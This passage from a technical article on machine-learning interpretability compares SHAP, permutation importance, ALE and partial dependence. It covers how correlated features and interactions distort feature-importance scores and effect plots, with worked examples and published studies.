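Liu and Yu recommend using both families, first ranking the features with SHAP or permutation importance and then plotting their effects, preferably with ALE. They prefer ALE to LIME because it covers the whole dataset, and to partial dependence because it handles correlated features better.

Many researchers stop after the first step. Liu and Yu tabulate 13 applications in the social sciences, of which six used SHAP alone. Four combined SHAP or permutation importance with ALE or partial dependence plots, including a study that ranked the predictors of success in environmental crowdfunding with SHAP and plotted them with ALE. Of the other three, one used SHAP with LIME, one used only ALE and one used only LIME. They also describe a 2025 study in which Zou and others trained a random forest on a travel survey from Guangzhou and assessed its features with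 SHAP. These examples are not a systematic review, so they can't show how common each combination is.

Ranking features before plotting them saves the researcher from reading hundreds of curves, but a feature below the cut-off is never plotted. In an additive model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is the mean absolute deviation of its effect curve. The rare diagnosis from the first section adds 5 to the prediction for 2 per cent of patients, so its mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.20. It therefore ranks below a feature with a straight-line effect that runs from −1 to 1. Liu and Yu suggest judging importance by the range of a feature's SHAP values, which would reverse the order because the ranges are 5 and 2.

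Ranking by permutation importance has a different risk. A feature like x in the noise example scores about zero, so the researcher would never see its curve. That would be a serious omission in an audit, where the auditor wants to find features that the model uses without good reason.

If a feature matters mainly through interactions, a researcher may select it for its high importance score and then find that its ALE curve is almost flat.

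ALE is usually fast enough to plot every feature, not just the top ones. For 200 features and 10,000 observations, all the ALE curves take 4 million predictions, while permutation importance with ten shuffles takes 20 million. A researcher could compute every curve, look for large jumps or unexpected directions, and then use importance scores to decide which features to study more closely.

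## What does correlation between features do to importance scores?

Permutation importance and SHAP both replace some of an observation's feature values with values from elsewhere in the data. When features are correlated, the choice of replacements can change a score fivefold or assign importance to a feature the model never uses.

Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Marginal sampling shuffles pregnancy status among all patients, so the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. Conditional sampling shuffles it only among patients of the same sex, so men always keep the value "not pregnant" and only the women's predictions can change. Every combination is realistic, but the score measures only what pregnancy status adds to the information already in sex.

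SHAP computes v(S), the average prediction when only the features in S are known, by sampling the other features either conditionally on the known ones or from their marginal distribution. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) using conditional sampling, but their software used marginal sampling as an approximation. Many papers call the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold" and the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold".

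### A linear example

Zhu and Apley calculate importance scores for linear models such as f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features follow standard normal distributions and have correlation ρ. If the model is correct, shuffling x₁ among all observations raises the squared error by 2β₁², regardless of ρ.

Conditional permutation replaces x₁ only with values that occur with the same x₂. These values have mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ², so the error rises by 2β₁²(1 − ρ²). With β₁ = 1, the score falls from 2 when the features are independent to 0.38 at ρ = 0.9, and it approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1.

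When β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, the model is f = x₁ and does not use x₂. Under conditional SHAP, the average prediction is 0 when neither feature is known, ρx₂ when only x₂ is known, and x₁ whenever x₁ is known. Learning x₂ first therefore changes the average by ρx₂, and learning it after x₁ changes nothing. The SHAP value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, ½ρx₂, and x₁ gets the rest, x₁ − ½ρx₂. The mean squares of these SHAP values are ρ²/4 for x₂ and 1 − ¾ρ² for x₁.

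| Score at ρ = 0.9 | x₁ | x₂ (not used by the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0 |
| Mean squared marginal SHAP | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared conditional SHAP | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Variance of the ALE curve | 1 | 0 |

Only conditional SHAP gives credit to the unused feature. Conditional permutation can't do so, because no replacement for x₂ alters the prediction.

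Conditional SHAP scores also depend on the sign of the correlation. If the model uses both features equally (β₁ = β₂ = 1), the score of x₁ is 1.13 at ρ = 0.9 but 0.06 at ρ = −0.9. In the second case, a high x₁ means that x₂ is probably low, so the two nearly cancel in the prediction.

The variance of the ALE curve stays at β₁² at every ρ. Like conditional permutation, ALE stays close to the data, but it adds up small steps across the whole range of x₁. Conditional permutation compares only values of x₁ that occur with the same x₂, and at ρ = 0.9 their standard deviation is 0.44 instead of 1. The marginal scores agree with ALE here, apart from the factor of 2 for permutation, because the calculation uses the exact function. With a fitted model, the marginal scores would also depend on how well the model extrapolates.

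Zhu and Apley regard the low conditional scores as a serious fault. An independent third feature with a coefficient of 0.5 would score 0.5 under conditional permutation, above the 0.38 of x₁, whose coefficient is twice as large. But the low score is useful to someone deciding whether to keep collecting x₁. If they dropped x₁ from the model f = x₁ and retrained, the new model would predict 0.9x₂, with a squared error only 0.19 higher.

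### How to sample conditionally

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, introduced conditional permutation to separate a feature's own contribution from what it shares with other features. In their example, hospitals that treat sicker patients have both more complications after surgery and more deaths, but the association between the two disappears among patients who are similarly ill. If a model already includes how ill the patients are, the complication rate adds little or nothing to its predictions of mortality.

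The method finds the features strongly correlated with the feature of interest. For each tree in the forest, it divides the observations into bins at the points where the tree splits those features, shuffles the feature of interest within each bin, and measures the rise in error. Narrow bins prevent most of the extrapolation. But Zhu and Apley point out that bins based on many correlated features have to be wide to contain enough observations, so some extrapolation can remain. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) added an adjustable threshold that moves the score towards the marginal or the conditional version.

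Conditional SHAP is harder to compute because it needs the distribution of the unknown features given every set of known ones. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) extends Kernel SHAP to correlated features, with options that include assuming a multivariate normal distribution and using similar observations in the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) proposes two methods for larger problems. One trains a generative model to produce realistic values for the unknown features, and the other trains a model to predict v(S) directly.

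Using the raw data without such a model can fail completely. If the explained observation shares no feature value with any other observation, as is common with continuous features, any one of its values identifies it and therefore its prediction. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same SHAP value after averaging over the orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset would have this effect. Treating nearby values as equal avoids the problem, but the results then depend on how close the values must be.

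### Inflated scores from shuffling

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) argue against shuffling features freely when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. They simulated an outcome from ten features, giving x₁ to x₅ a coefficient of 1 and x₉ a coefficient of 1.2. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for both random forests and neural networks, and often above x₉. Linear models kept the correct order. With weak correlation, the bias disappeared in larger samples.

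Hooker and Mentch attribute most of this inflation to extrapolation. Strobl and colleagues found another cause in the way forests are grown. In their simulation, x₄ had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with three influential features. When each split could consider only one randomly chosen feature, the trees' first splits used x₄ as often as the influential features. A positive score for x₄ can therefore correctly show that the forest uses x₄ and still be misleading about the process that generated the data.

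Ewald and colleagues show that marginal permutation can mislead even without extrapolation error. In their example, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the model is f = x₁ − x₂, and the outcome is unrelated to either feature. The model always predicts zero on real data. Shuffling x₁ makes it differ from x₂, which raises the squared error from 1 to 3 and gives x₁ an importance of 2. Conditional permutation gives x₁ an importance of zero, because x₁ must still equal x₂ and so its values don't change.

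Hooker and Mentch recommend either conditional permutation or retraining the model after removing or shuffling the feature. They prove that for linear models these alternatives all measure nearly the same thing, except that removing the feature gives half the score. On the bicycle data, air temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it in a trained forest, but as quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling, probably because the retrained forest could use "feeling" temperature, a near-duplicate, instead.

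Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that their alternatives give low scores to correlated features, which they call the compensation effect. In the linear example with β₁ = β₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, removing either feature and retraining raises the squared error by only 0.19, while removing both raises it by 3.8. An analyst who dropped every feature with a low score could therefore lose most of the model's accuracy. They suggest testing pairs of features together, although the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features.

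Simulations of random forests also show the compensation effect. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports that the usual scores favoured influential features correlated with others. The conditional scores favoured influential, uncorrelated features when several features were candidates at each split. Neither pattern matched the model that generated the data.

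### SHAP values for unused features

The main defence of marginal sampling comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a real-world characteristic from the number entered into the model. A person's height and weight are related, but anyone can enter a new height without changing the weight. Setting an input this way is an intervention, and the resulting average prediction is exactly the marginal one. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how the characteristics influence each other in the world, because the question concerns only the model.

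Janzing and colleagues give an example with the model f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each feature, while marginal SHAP gives the whole 0.5 to x₁, the only feature the model uses. They therefore consider marginal SHAP, which the SHAP software uses as a shortcut, to be the correct definition, and they warned other researchers against "improving" it.

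Sundararajan and Najmi also object to giving credit to unused features. They require an explanation to satisfy the Dummy axiom, under which a feature that never affects the model's output gets zero. In their diabetes example, a linear model used only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a feature could wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley rather than marginal averaging. It replaces unknown features with the values of one chosen reference observation, which satisfies the axiom but can still create implausible combinations of feature values.

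Frye and colleagues argue that a score of zero can be misleading too. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, yet its marginal SHAP score for sex was zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores. The marginal score correctly shows that the retrained network no longer responds to the sex column, but the network may still treat men and women differently, since other features can reveal a person's sex.

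Marginal SHAP can also be manipulated. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes how Slack and others trained a model that differed from the original only at unrealistic inputs, which let them change its SHAP values.

A simulation of outlier detection gives stronger evidence against marginal sampling, because the correct explanation was known. Frye and colleagues created observations with 20 features that normally agreed with one another, apart from noise. In the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. Their model detected every outlier, so a correct explanation should have given those five features the largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP failed to do so in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and about two-thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal sampling mixes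 values from different observations and so creates new outliers, which distort the averages it uses to explain the original outlier.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They call marginal SHAP true to the model because it credits only the inputs the model uses, and conditional SHAP true to the data because it spreads credit among correlated features that carry the same information. They tested each version on a task they thought would suit it.

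Chen and colleagues' first task was to lower loan applicants' predicted risk of default. They trained a logistic regression on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was certain in advance because, in a logistic regression, replacing a feature with its average lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value, so no other ranking could do better. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) drops this assumption by including known causal links between features in the calculation.

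The second task was to find genes that influence a patient's response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did, because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that keeps correlated features together. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while part of the conditional SHAP calculation took six hours.

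The model f = x₁, with an unused x₂ and a correlation of 0.9, shows how different questions call for different scores.

| Question | Answer | Score that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Would changing x₂ alone change the prediction? | No | Marginal SHAP or ALE |
| How much would the squared error rise if a faulty sensor replaced x₁ with random past readings? | 2 | Marginal permutation |
| How much would it rise if we stopped measuring x₁ and retrained the model? | 0.19 | Retraining, or half the conditional permutation score |
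| Does knowing x₂ help someone to guess the prediction? | Yes | Conditional SHAP |

A model with a faulty sensor would really have to deal with implausible combinations of feature values, so a score can reasonably depend on them in that case. They are irrelevant to the question about retraining, where a score that depends on them could be badly wrong. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know whether measuring a certain biomarker is necessary for the best predictions. That depends on what the biomarker adds to the other measurements, so the doctor needs a conditional score.

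Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from four features that did not include body mass index (BMI). Conditional SHAP still gave credit to BMI because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. They suggest using conditional SHAP to detect models that depend indirectly on a sensitive feature, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could also find the features correlated with it. An auditor would also need a marginal score to tell whether the model uses the sensitive feature directly.

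### Results since 2025

Researchers still disagree about which version of SHAP should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and estimates it with models pretrained for tabular data. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional SHAP, warns that marginal values are misleading when features are highly dependent. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial and compares both versions on census data.

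In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose a new form of conditional permutation. They transform each feature to have a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors among the observations, add them back to the predictions and return the result to the original scale. They prove that the new data have the same distribution as the original if the transformed features are jointly normal.

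On Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature test, the new scores for linear models and neural networks were close to their target values, while those for random forests varied more. The target for x₁ and x₂ was 0.167 without correlation and 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. Borgonovo and colleagues define these targets by conditional sampling, so the test shows that the new scores can estimate conditional importance, but not that conditional importance is the right thing to measure. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ counts as less important than x₇, whose target is 0.044, even though x₁ has a coefficient of 1 and x₇ has a coefficient of 0.5.

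Their results for real house prices in Boston show the problem with marginal sampling more clearly. A linear regression with interactions between every pair of features predicted new prices well (R² of about 0.92). Marginal permutation gave the feature ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, a score of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. With the new method, the score fell to 0.72. For one house with a predicted price of $6,000, marginal SHAP gave the property-tax rate a SHAP value of $448,000. One of the predictions used to calculate that value was a price of about minus $1 million.

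Conditional methods can also give different scores from one another. Borgonovo and colleagues tried knockoffs too, which are artificial copies of the features designed to preserve their correlations. Knockoffs gave ZN a score of 54, about 75 times its score under the other conditional method. Both methods are designed to produce realistic data, so a difference this large must come from how they approximate the relationships between the features.

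The random forest's scores changed much less. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict minus $1 million. Its predictions can still be wrong enough to change the order of the features, which is compatible with the inflated rankings that Hooker and Mentch found. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the model's predictions before and after shuffling. In the Boston regression, the plot showed a long tail of extreme predictions that nearly disappeared under their method. The plot would be less useful for a forest, whose wrong predictions stay within the normal range.

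## Can a flat ALE curve hide a feature the model relies on?

It can, because an ALE curve shows averages, and large effects in opposite directions can average to zero. Gkolemis and colleagues illustrate this in *RHALE* with a function they took from Goldstein and colleagues' work on ICE plots:

f = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·1[x₃ > 0].

The term 1[x₃ > 0] equals 1 when x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. The prediction therefore falls by 5 per unit of x₂ when x₃ is negative and rises by 5 per unit when x₃ is positive. The three features are independent, and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The table gives the results for a model that has learned this function exactly.

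| Feature | ALE curve | Permutation importance | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Rises gently, 0.2 per unit | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| x₂ | Flat | 16.7 | 1.25 |
| x₃ | Flat | 16.7 | 1.25 |

Only x₁ has a visible ALE curve, but it hardly matters to the model's predictions. Shuffling x₂ gives each observation a wrong value to multiply by 5 or −5, and shuffling x₃ reverses the sign of x₂'s slope for half of the observations. Both raise the squared error by the same amount, about 600 times the increase from shuffling x₁. SHAP splits the interaction equally between x₂ and x₃, so their SHAP scores also match.

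### How the effects cancel

In any interval of x₂, about half of the observations have a slope of −5 and half have a slope of 5, so the average is zero. For x₃, the prediction changes only in the interval that contains 0, where it changes by 10x₂. This change ranges from −10 to 10 and also averages zero. The partial dependence curves are flat too, as in Goldstein and colleagues' simulation.

The curve for x₂ is exactly flat only because x₃ is positive for half of the observations. If x₃ were positive for 60 per cent of them, the average slope would be 1. The curve would then rise moderately, although no observation has a slope of 1 and 40 per cent have a slope of −5. Partial cancellation like this is probably the greater danger in practice, because analysts are less likely to question a moderate slope than a flat line for a feature they expect to matter.

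Any measure of the height or spread of the curves for x₂ and x₃ would also be zero. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) proposes effect sizes based on ALE, but cautions that simple summaries of an overall effect can hide important details.

### Showing the spread of the slopes

RHALE adds the missing information by measuring heterogeneity, the spread of individual observations' local effects around their average. If μ(z) is the average slope among observations whose feature value is z, the heterogeneity at z is σ(z), where

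σ²(z) = E[(∂f/∂x_s − μ(z))² | X_s = z]

and x_s is the feature of interest. For x₂, every slope is 5 or −5 and the average is 0, so σ is 5 everywhere. For x₁, every slope is 0.2 and σ is 0. An analyst who sees a flat curve with a σ of 5 knows that the model uses x₂ and that its effects cancel.

RHALE computes the standard deviation of the slopes within each interval. The upper panel of its plot shows the ALE curve inside a shaded band. The lower panel shows the average slope and standard deviation for each interval, along with a violin plot of the slopes.

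If the model is additive in a feature, σ is zero, so a true σ above zero means that the feature interacts with another. But the estimated σ can be above zero even without interactions. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the variance within an interval is the true heterogeneity plus a term for how much the average slope changes across the interval. For f = x₁² with x₁ between 0 and 1, the slopes run from 0 to 2. A single interval would give a standard deviation of 0.58, although the model has only one feature and therefore no interactions. RHALE chooses its intervals partly to keep this error small.

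The shaded band is harder to interpret than the lower panel. Its half-width at any point is

√(Σₖ Δₖ²σₖ²),

where Δₖ is the width of interval k, σₖ is the standard deviation of its slopes, and the sum runs over the intervals up to that point. For x₂, one interval from −1 to 1 gives a half-width of 10 at the right-hand end. Twenty equal intervals give 2.2, and a hundred give 1. The band shrinks because the formula adds up the intervals as if an observation's deviation in one had nothing to do with its deviation in the next. In this model, an observation with a slope of −5 keeps that slope across the whole range of x₂. The standard deviation in the lower panel is 5 however many intervals there are, so it is the safer number to read.

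A standard deviation also doesn't show whether the slopes form two opposed groups or a continuous spread. Slopes that follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 would produce the same band as slopes of 5 and −5. The violin plots show this difference within each interval, but they don't show whether the observations with negative slopes are similar across intervals.

A feature's effects can be highly heterogeneous without cancelling out in the average curve. Gkolemis and colleagues trained a neural network on California housing data to predict the median house value of a block, with an average error of $37,000. The effects of latitude and median income both varied a great deal between blocks. The predicted value still fell with latitude and rose with income for almost all blocks, so the two average curves showed the right direction for nearly every block.

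### A switch that derivatives miss

This model's prediction depends on x₃, even though RHALE gives x₃ a flat curve and zero heterogeneity. If x₂ is 0.8 and x₁ is 0, moving x₃ from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the prediction from −4 to 4. Gkolemis and colleagues wrongly take the RHALE result as confirmation that x₃ is unrelated to the output, arguing that the term containing x₃ belongs to the effect of x₂.

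RHALE misses this change because it uses derivatives, and the derivative is zero on both sides of the jump. DALE can't explain a decision tree for the same reason.

The standard ALE estimator does capture the jump. In the interval that contains 0, its differences equal 10x₂ and average zero, so the curve stays flat, but their standard deviation is 5.8, compared with 0 in every other interval. An analyst who plotted this standard deviation would see that x₃ matters and that it acts as a switch near 0.

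A neural network would replace the jump with a steep but smooth ramp, which derivatives could detect only if some observations fell on it. If the ramp ran from −0.01 to 0.01, each observation would have a 1 per cent chance of falling on it. With the 100 observations in the RHALE example, the chance that none did would be more than a third.

### Plotting two features together

A large spread shows that x₂ interacts with at least one other feature but doesn't identify which. Second-order ALE shows the interaction between two chosen features as a surface. Apley and Zhu estimate this surface in five steps.

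1. Cut the range of each feature into K intervals, which gives a grid of K² cells.
2. For each observation, get the model's predictions at the four corners of its own cell, leaving all other features unchanged.
3. Calculate how much the prediction changes along the cell's upper edge and along its lower edge, and subtract the second change from the first.
4. Average these double differences within each cell, then add up the averages over all cells to the left and below.
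5. Subtract the main effects of both features from the surface, and then a constant so that it averages zero.

The table shows the double difference for one cell of the example, with x₁ = 0.

| | Prediction at x₂ = 0.2 | Prediction at x₂ = 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₃ = −0.1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The double difference is 1 − (−1) = 2. In an additive model, both rows would change by the same amount, so the double difference would be zero.

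Adding up the cells of the example gives a surface of 10(x₂ + 1) where x₃ is positive and 0 elsewhere. This surface still contains main effects because the starting point of the accumulation is arbitrary. On average, it rises by 5 per unit of x₂ and jumps by 10 at x₃ = 0. Subtracting these two effects and centring the result leaves 5x₂ where x₃ is positive and −5x₂ elsewhere. This is the whole interaction between x₂ and x₃, and adding the curve for x₁ to it gives f exactly.

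Apley and Zhu prove that any differentiable model splits into ALE effects in this way:

f(x) = E[f(X)] + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₗ(xⱼ, xₗ) + effects of three or more features,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Their decomposition theorem also guarantees that the parts don't overlap. If an analyst treated one part, such as fⱼₗ, as a model and computed its ALE effects, the result would be fⱼₗ for that pair and zero for every other feature or combination. No other way of dividing f has this property.

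A pure interaction must therefore have flat single-feature curves. The flat lines for x₂ and x₃ show their main effects correctly, but a main effect may not capture everything the model does with a feature.

The theorem resembles older results on functional ANOVA, a family of methods that also split a function into main effects and interactions. When features are correlated, versions of functional ANOVA that avoid extrapolation must estimate the joint distribution of all the features and solve for all the effects at once. ALE needs no such estimate, and an analyst can compute just the effects of interest without the rest. However, ALE effects are not orthogonal in the usual sense, so their variances need not add up to the variance of the predictions. Apley and Zhu think this matters little for plotting. They point out that for f = x₁ + x₂ with correlated features, any decomposition with uncorrelated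 main effects would fail to return x₁ and x₂.

Cancellation can also happen in two-feature plots. If f = x₁x₂x₃ and the features are independent with averages of zero, every single-feature curve and every two-feature surface is flat. The spread of the slopes still reveals the interaction. The slope in x₁ is x₂x₃, which has a standard deviation of 0.33 if each feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Since 12 features already form 66 pairs, it makes sense to check the spread for each feature before plotting any pairs.

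### Age, working hours and income

In an early version of their paper, Apley and Zhu apply second-order ALE to the 1994 US census records of 30,162 people. A boosted tree model used 12 features to predict the log-odds that a person earned more than $50,000. The single-feature curve for age rises until about 50 and then gradually declines. The curve for education rises throughout, with its largest jumps at the bachelor's, master's and doctoral or professional degrees. The curve for weekly working hours rises until about 50 and is steepest between 30 and 50.

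The surface for age and working hours excludes the main effects of both features. Between 35 and 80 hours a week, it rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. Apley and Zhu warn against concluding from this fall that the model predicts lower incomes for 75-year-olds who work longer hours. To see how the prediction changes for 75-year-olds, the reader has to add the curve for working hours to the surface. The sum rises by about 0.6, which implies that the curve rises by about 1.1.

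| Change from 35 to 80 hours | Age 25 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Working-hours curve | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Two-feature surface | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Total change in log-odds | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Factor by which the odds rise | 4.1 | 1.8 |

Longer hours therefore go with higher predicted odds at both ages, but the increase is much smaller at 75. The surface shows only how each age group departs from the average pattern. Software could prevent the misreading by plotting the sum of the surface and the main effects, although the interaction would then be harder to see.

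Some cells of the grid contained no people. Apley and Zhu fill these with the average from the nearest cell with data and mark them with black rectangles. Because the method adds up cells from left to right and from bottom to top, a filled-in value also affects every cell above and to the right of it. Few 75-year-olds are likely to work 80 hours a week, so the figures for that corner of the plot are less reliable than those for the middle.

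The partial dependence plots for the same model were nearly identical to the ALE plots, so accuracy is no reason to prefer ALE for the census data. However, the two-feature ALE plot took 15 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for the partial dependence version.

### How much of an interaction belongs to a main effect?

When features are correlated and interact, ALE and partial dependence divide the same prediction differently between main effects and interaction. For f = x₁x₂ with standard normal features and correlation ρ, the ALE curve for x₁ is ½ρ(x₁² − 1) and partial dependence is zero, as derived earlier. Partial dependence assigns all of x₁x₂ to the interaction, while second-order ALE gives x₁x₂ − ½ρ(x₁² + x₂²). The table applies both methods to the observation (2, 1), where the prediction is 2, with ρ = 0.5.

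| Part of the prediction | ALE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 |
| Main effect of x₁ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Main effect of x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.75 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

The early version of Apley and Zhu's paper gives the main effect as ρ(x₁² − 1), without the ½. This must be an error, because subtracting a curve twice as steep would leave the interaction surface with a nonzero main effect, which contradicts their theorem.

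If ρ is zero, ALE and partial dependence both give flat curves for x₁ and x₂ because the effects cancel completely. As the correlation grows, the ALE curve bends into a parabola while partial dependence stays flat, so whether an ALE curve hides an interaction depends on the data as well as the model. The interaction also shows in the spread of the slopes at any value of x₁, but this spread is √(1 − ρ²), which falls from 1 without correlation to 0.44 at ρ = 0.9.

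Apley and Zhu consider the choice between zero and the parabola largely academic. They say that when dependent features interact strongly, it is unclear whether main effects mean anything, or whether it is desirable to recover the factors of a product, as partial dependence does.

Grömping rejects this defence. She argues that a main effect should not change with the correlation between features, and that ALE has the same kind of flaw as the M plot because it includes part of the interaction in the main effect. In her view, Apley and Zhu's reasoning would justify the M plot just as well. She considers ALE defective whenever correlation and interaction are both important.

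Her own example suggests the two methods are less alike than this implies. The table again uses her model f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, with a correlation of −0.9.

| x₂ | Average x₁ at this x₂ | Model's slope in x₂ at that x₁ | ALE slope | Partial dependence slope | M plot slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.5 | −0.94 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.66 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.5 | −2.38 |

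The ALE slope always equals the model's average response to a small change in x₂ among observations with that value of x₂. The M plot slopes downwards throughout, even though a small increase in x₂ would raise the prediction for a typical observation in every row. Unlike an M plot, an ALE curve is always flat for a feature that the model ignores, because all the differences in prediction are zero.

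Grömping is right that ALE doesn't give one effect averaged over the whole population. Someone who wants that average needs the 0.5 from partial dependence, provided the model predicts well at combinations such as high x₁ with high x₂. Accelerated Data Science's software documentation page *Accumulated Local Effects* describes ALE more modestly as "partially isolating" the effects of other features.

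She also objects that second-order ALE plots omit the part of the interaction that ALE has already assigned to the main effects. The surface alone does omit that part, but the single-feature curves include it, which is another reason to read the two together.

### One curve from many different observations

The same table shows why an ALE curve need not match how the prediction changes for any single observation. The slopes on the left of the curve come from observations with an x₁ of about 13.6, and those on the right from observations with an x₁ of about 6.4, so the curve gradually flattens. For a single observation with x₁ = 10, the prediction would follow a straight line with a slope of 0.5.

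A flat ALE curve can hide a feature the model relies on even when the heterogeneity band is narrow. Gkolemis and colleagues tested RHALE on a function of the sum s = x₁ + x₂. The prediction is s until s reaches ½, then 1 − s until s reaches 1, and 0 after that. The features run from about 0 to 1, and x₂ is almost equal to x₁. The ALE curve for x₁ rises until 0.25, falls until 0.5 and then stays level. The heterogeneity is close to zero because observations with the same x₁ have nearly the same x₂ and therefore the same slope.

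x₁ interacts with x₂ here because the turning point depends on x₂, although the paper states that x₁ has no interactions. For the observation (0.1, 0.1), raising x₁ alone would increase the prediction until x₁ reached 0.4, well past the peak of the ALE curve. RHALE compares observations within an interval, so it can't detect differences between observations in different intervals. The ICE lines show these differences and accurately describe the function at points far from the data, though Gkolemis and colleagues call them misleading.

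An ALE curve can show a slope that partial dependence, which follows each observation across the whole range, nearly misses. This happened with one of Grömping's random forests. She trained it on data from the model in the table, with the correlation of −0.9. It explained 95.3 per cent of the variation in the training outcomes but predicted badly in the corners without data. Each observation's ICE line tended to rise slightly near the observation's actual value of x₂ and to fall elsewhere. The partial dependence curve, which averages these lines, was almost flat. The ALE curve, which adds up the short rising stretches, had roughly the slope of the data-generating process in the middle of the range.

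No observation's line in this forest looked like the ALE curve, which supports the objection. But the falling parts of those lines were errors, because in the true model the prediction rises with x₂ whenever x₁ is above 5, as it was for more than 99 per cent of observations. The ALE curve, assembled from many observations, was closer to the truth than the complete lines of individual observations. Grömping acknowledges that ALE's conceptual flaw seems less pronounced for such models, but she still doubts that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable.

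ALE suits small changes, such as one more hour of work a week. For a large change that a particular person could make, such as moving from 20 to 50 hours, the analyst can compare the model's predictions for that person at both values. This works only if the training data include similar people who work 50 hours.

### Separate curves for separate groups

Another way to deal with cancellation is to draw a separate curve for each group of observations that responds in the same way. Grömping proposes stratified partial dependence plots, which group the ICE lines by the value of another feature and average each group separately. Each curve covers only the range that occurs in its group, which avoids much of the extrapolation. She applied this to a random forest that predicted the fuel economy of 392 cars. Predicted fuel economy fell with engine displacement in most groups. The decline was steepest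 for the fifth of cars with the lowest horsepower and nearly disappeared for the fifth with the highest.

An analyst who doesn't know which feature to group by can use REPID, a method that Herbinger and two co-authors published in 2022, to find the groups automatically with a decision tree. Its splits make the ICE lines in each group similar in shape, rather than making the outcomes similar as an ordinary tree does. REPID handles one feature of interest at a time, so the groups usually differ between features. Because it uses ICE lines, it also extrapolates to feature combinations that the data may not contain.

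GADGET, the later algorithm by Herbinger and colleagues, removes both restrictions. It can search for groups that suit several features at once, and it works with ALE, partial dependence or SHAP. The version for ALE starts from the slopes within each interval. For every possible split, it adds up the squared differences between the slopes in each resulting group and that group's average. It keeps the split with the smallest total and repeats the search within each group.

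The table shows how several splits would affect the variance of the slopes for x₂ in the RHALE example.

| Split | Average variance of the slopes within groups |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| x₁ at 0 | 25 |
| x₂ at 0 | 25 |
| x₃ at 0.5 | 16.7 |
| x₃ at 0 | 0 |

The best split is x₃ at 0. It replaces the single flat curve for x₂ with a line of slope −5 for one group and a line of slope 5 for the other. It also removes the heterogeneity of x₃, because x₃ no longer crosses 0 within either group.

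Herbinger and colleagues used a nearly identical function in the simulation described earlier. With partial dependence, a single split near x₃ = 0 removed 99 per cent of the heterogeneity. They then made x₁, the feature whose slope changes sign, closely follow x₃. This made the ICE lines extend far beyond the data, but the ALE version of the method still split on the right feature at approximately the right place.

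They also show the benefit on the bicycle data, where the predicted effect of the hour of day differs between working days and other days. A single average curve mixes the two patterns.

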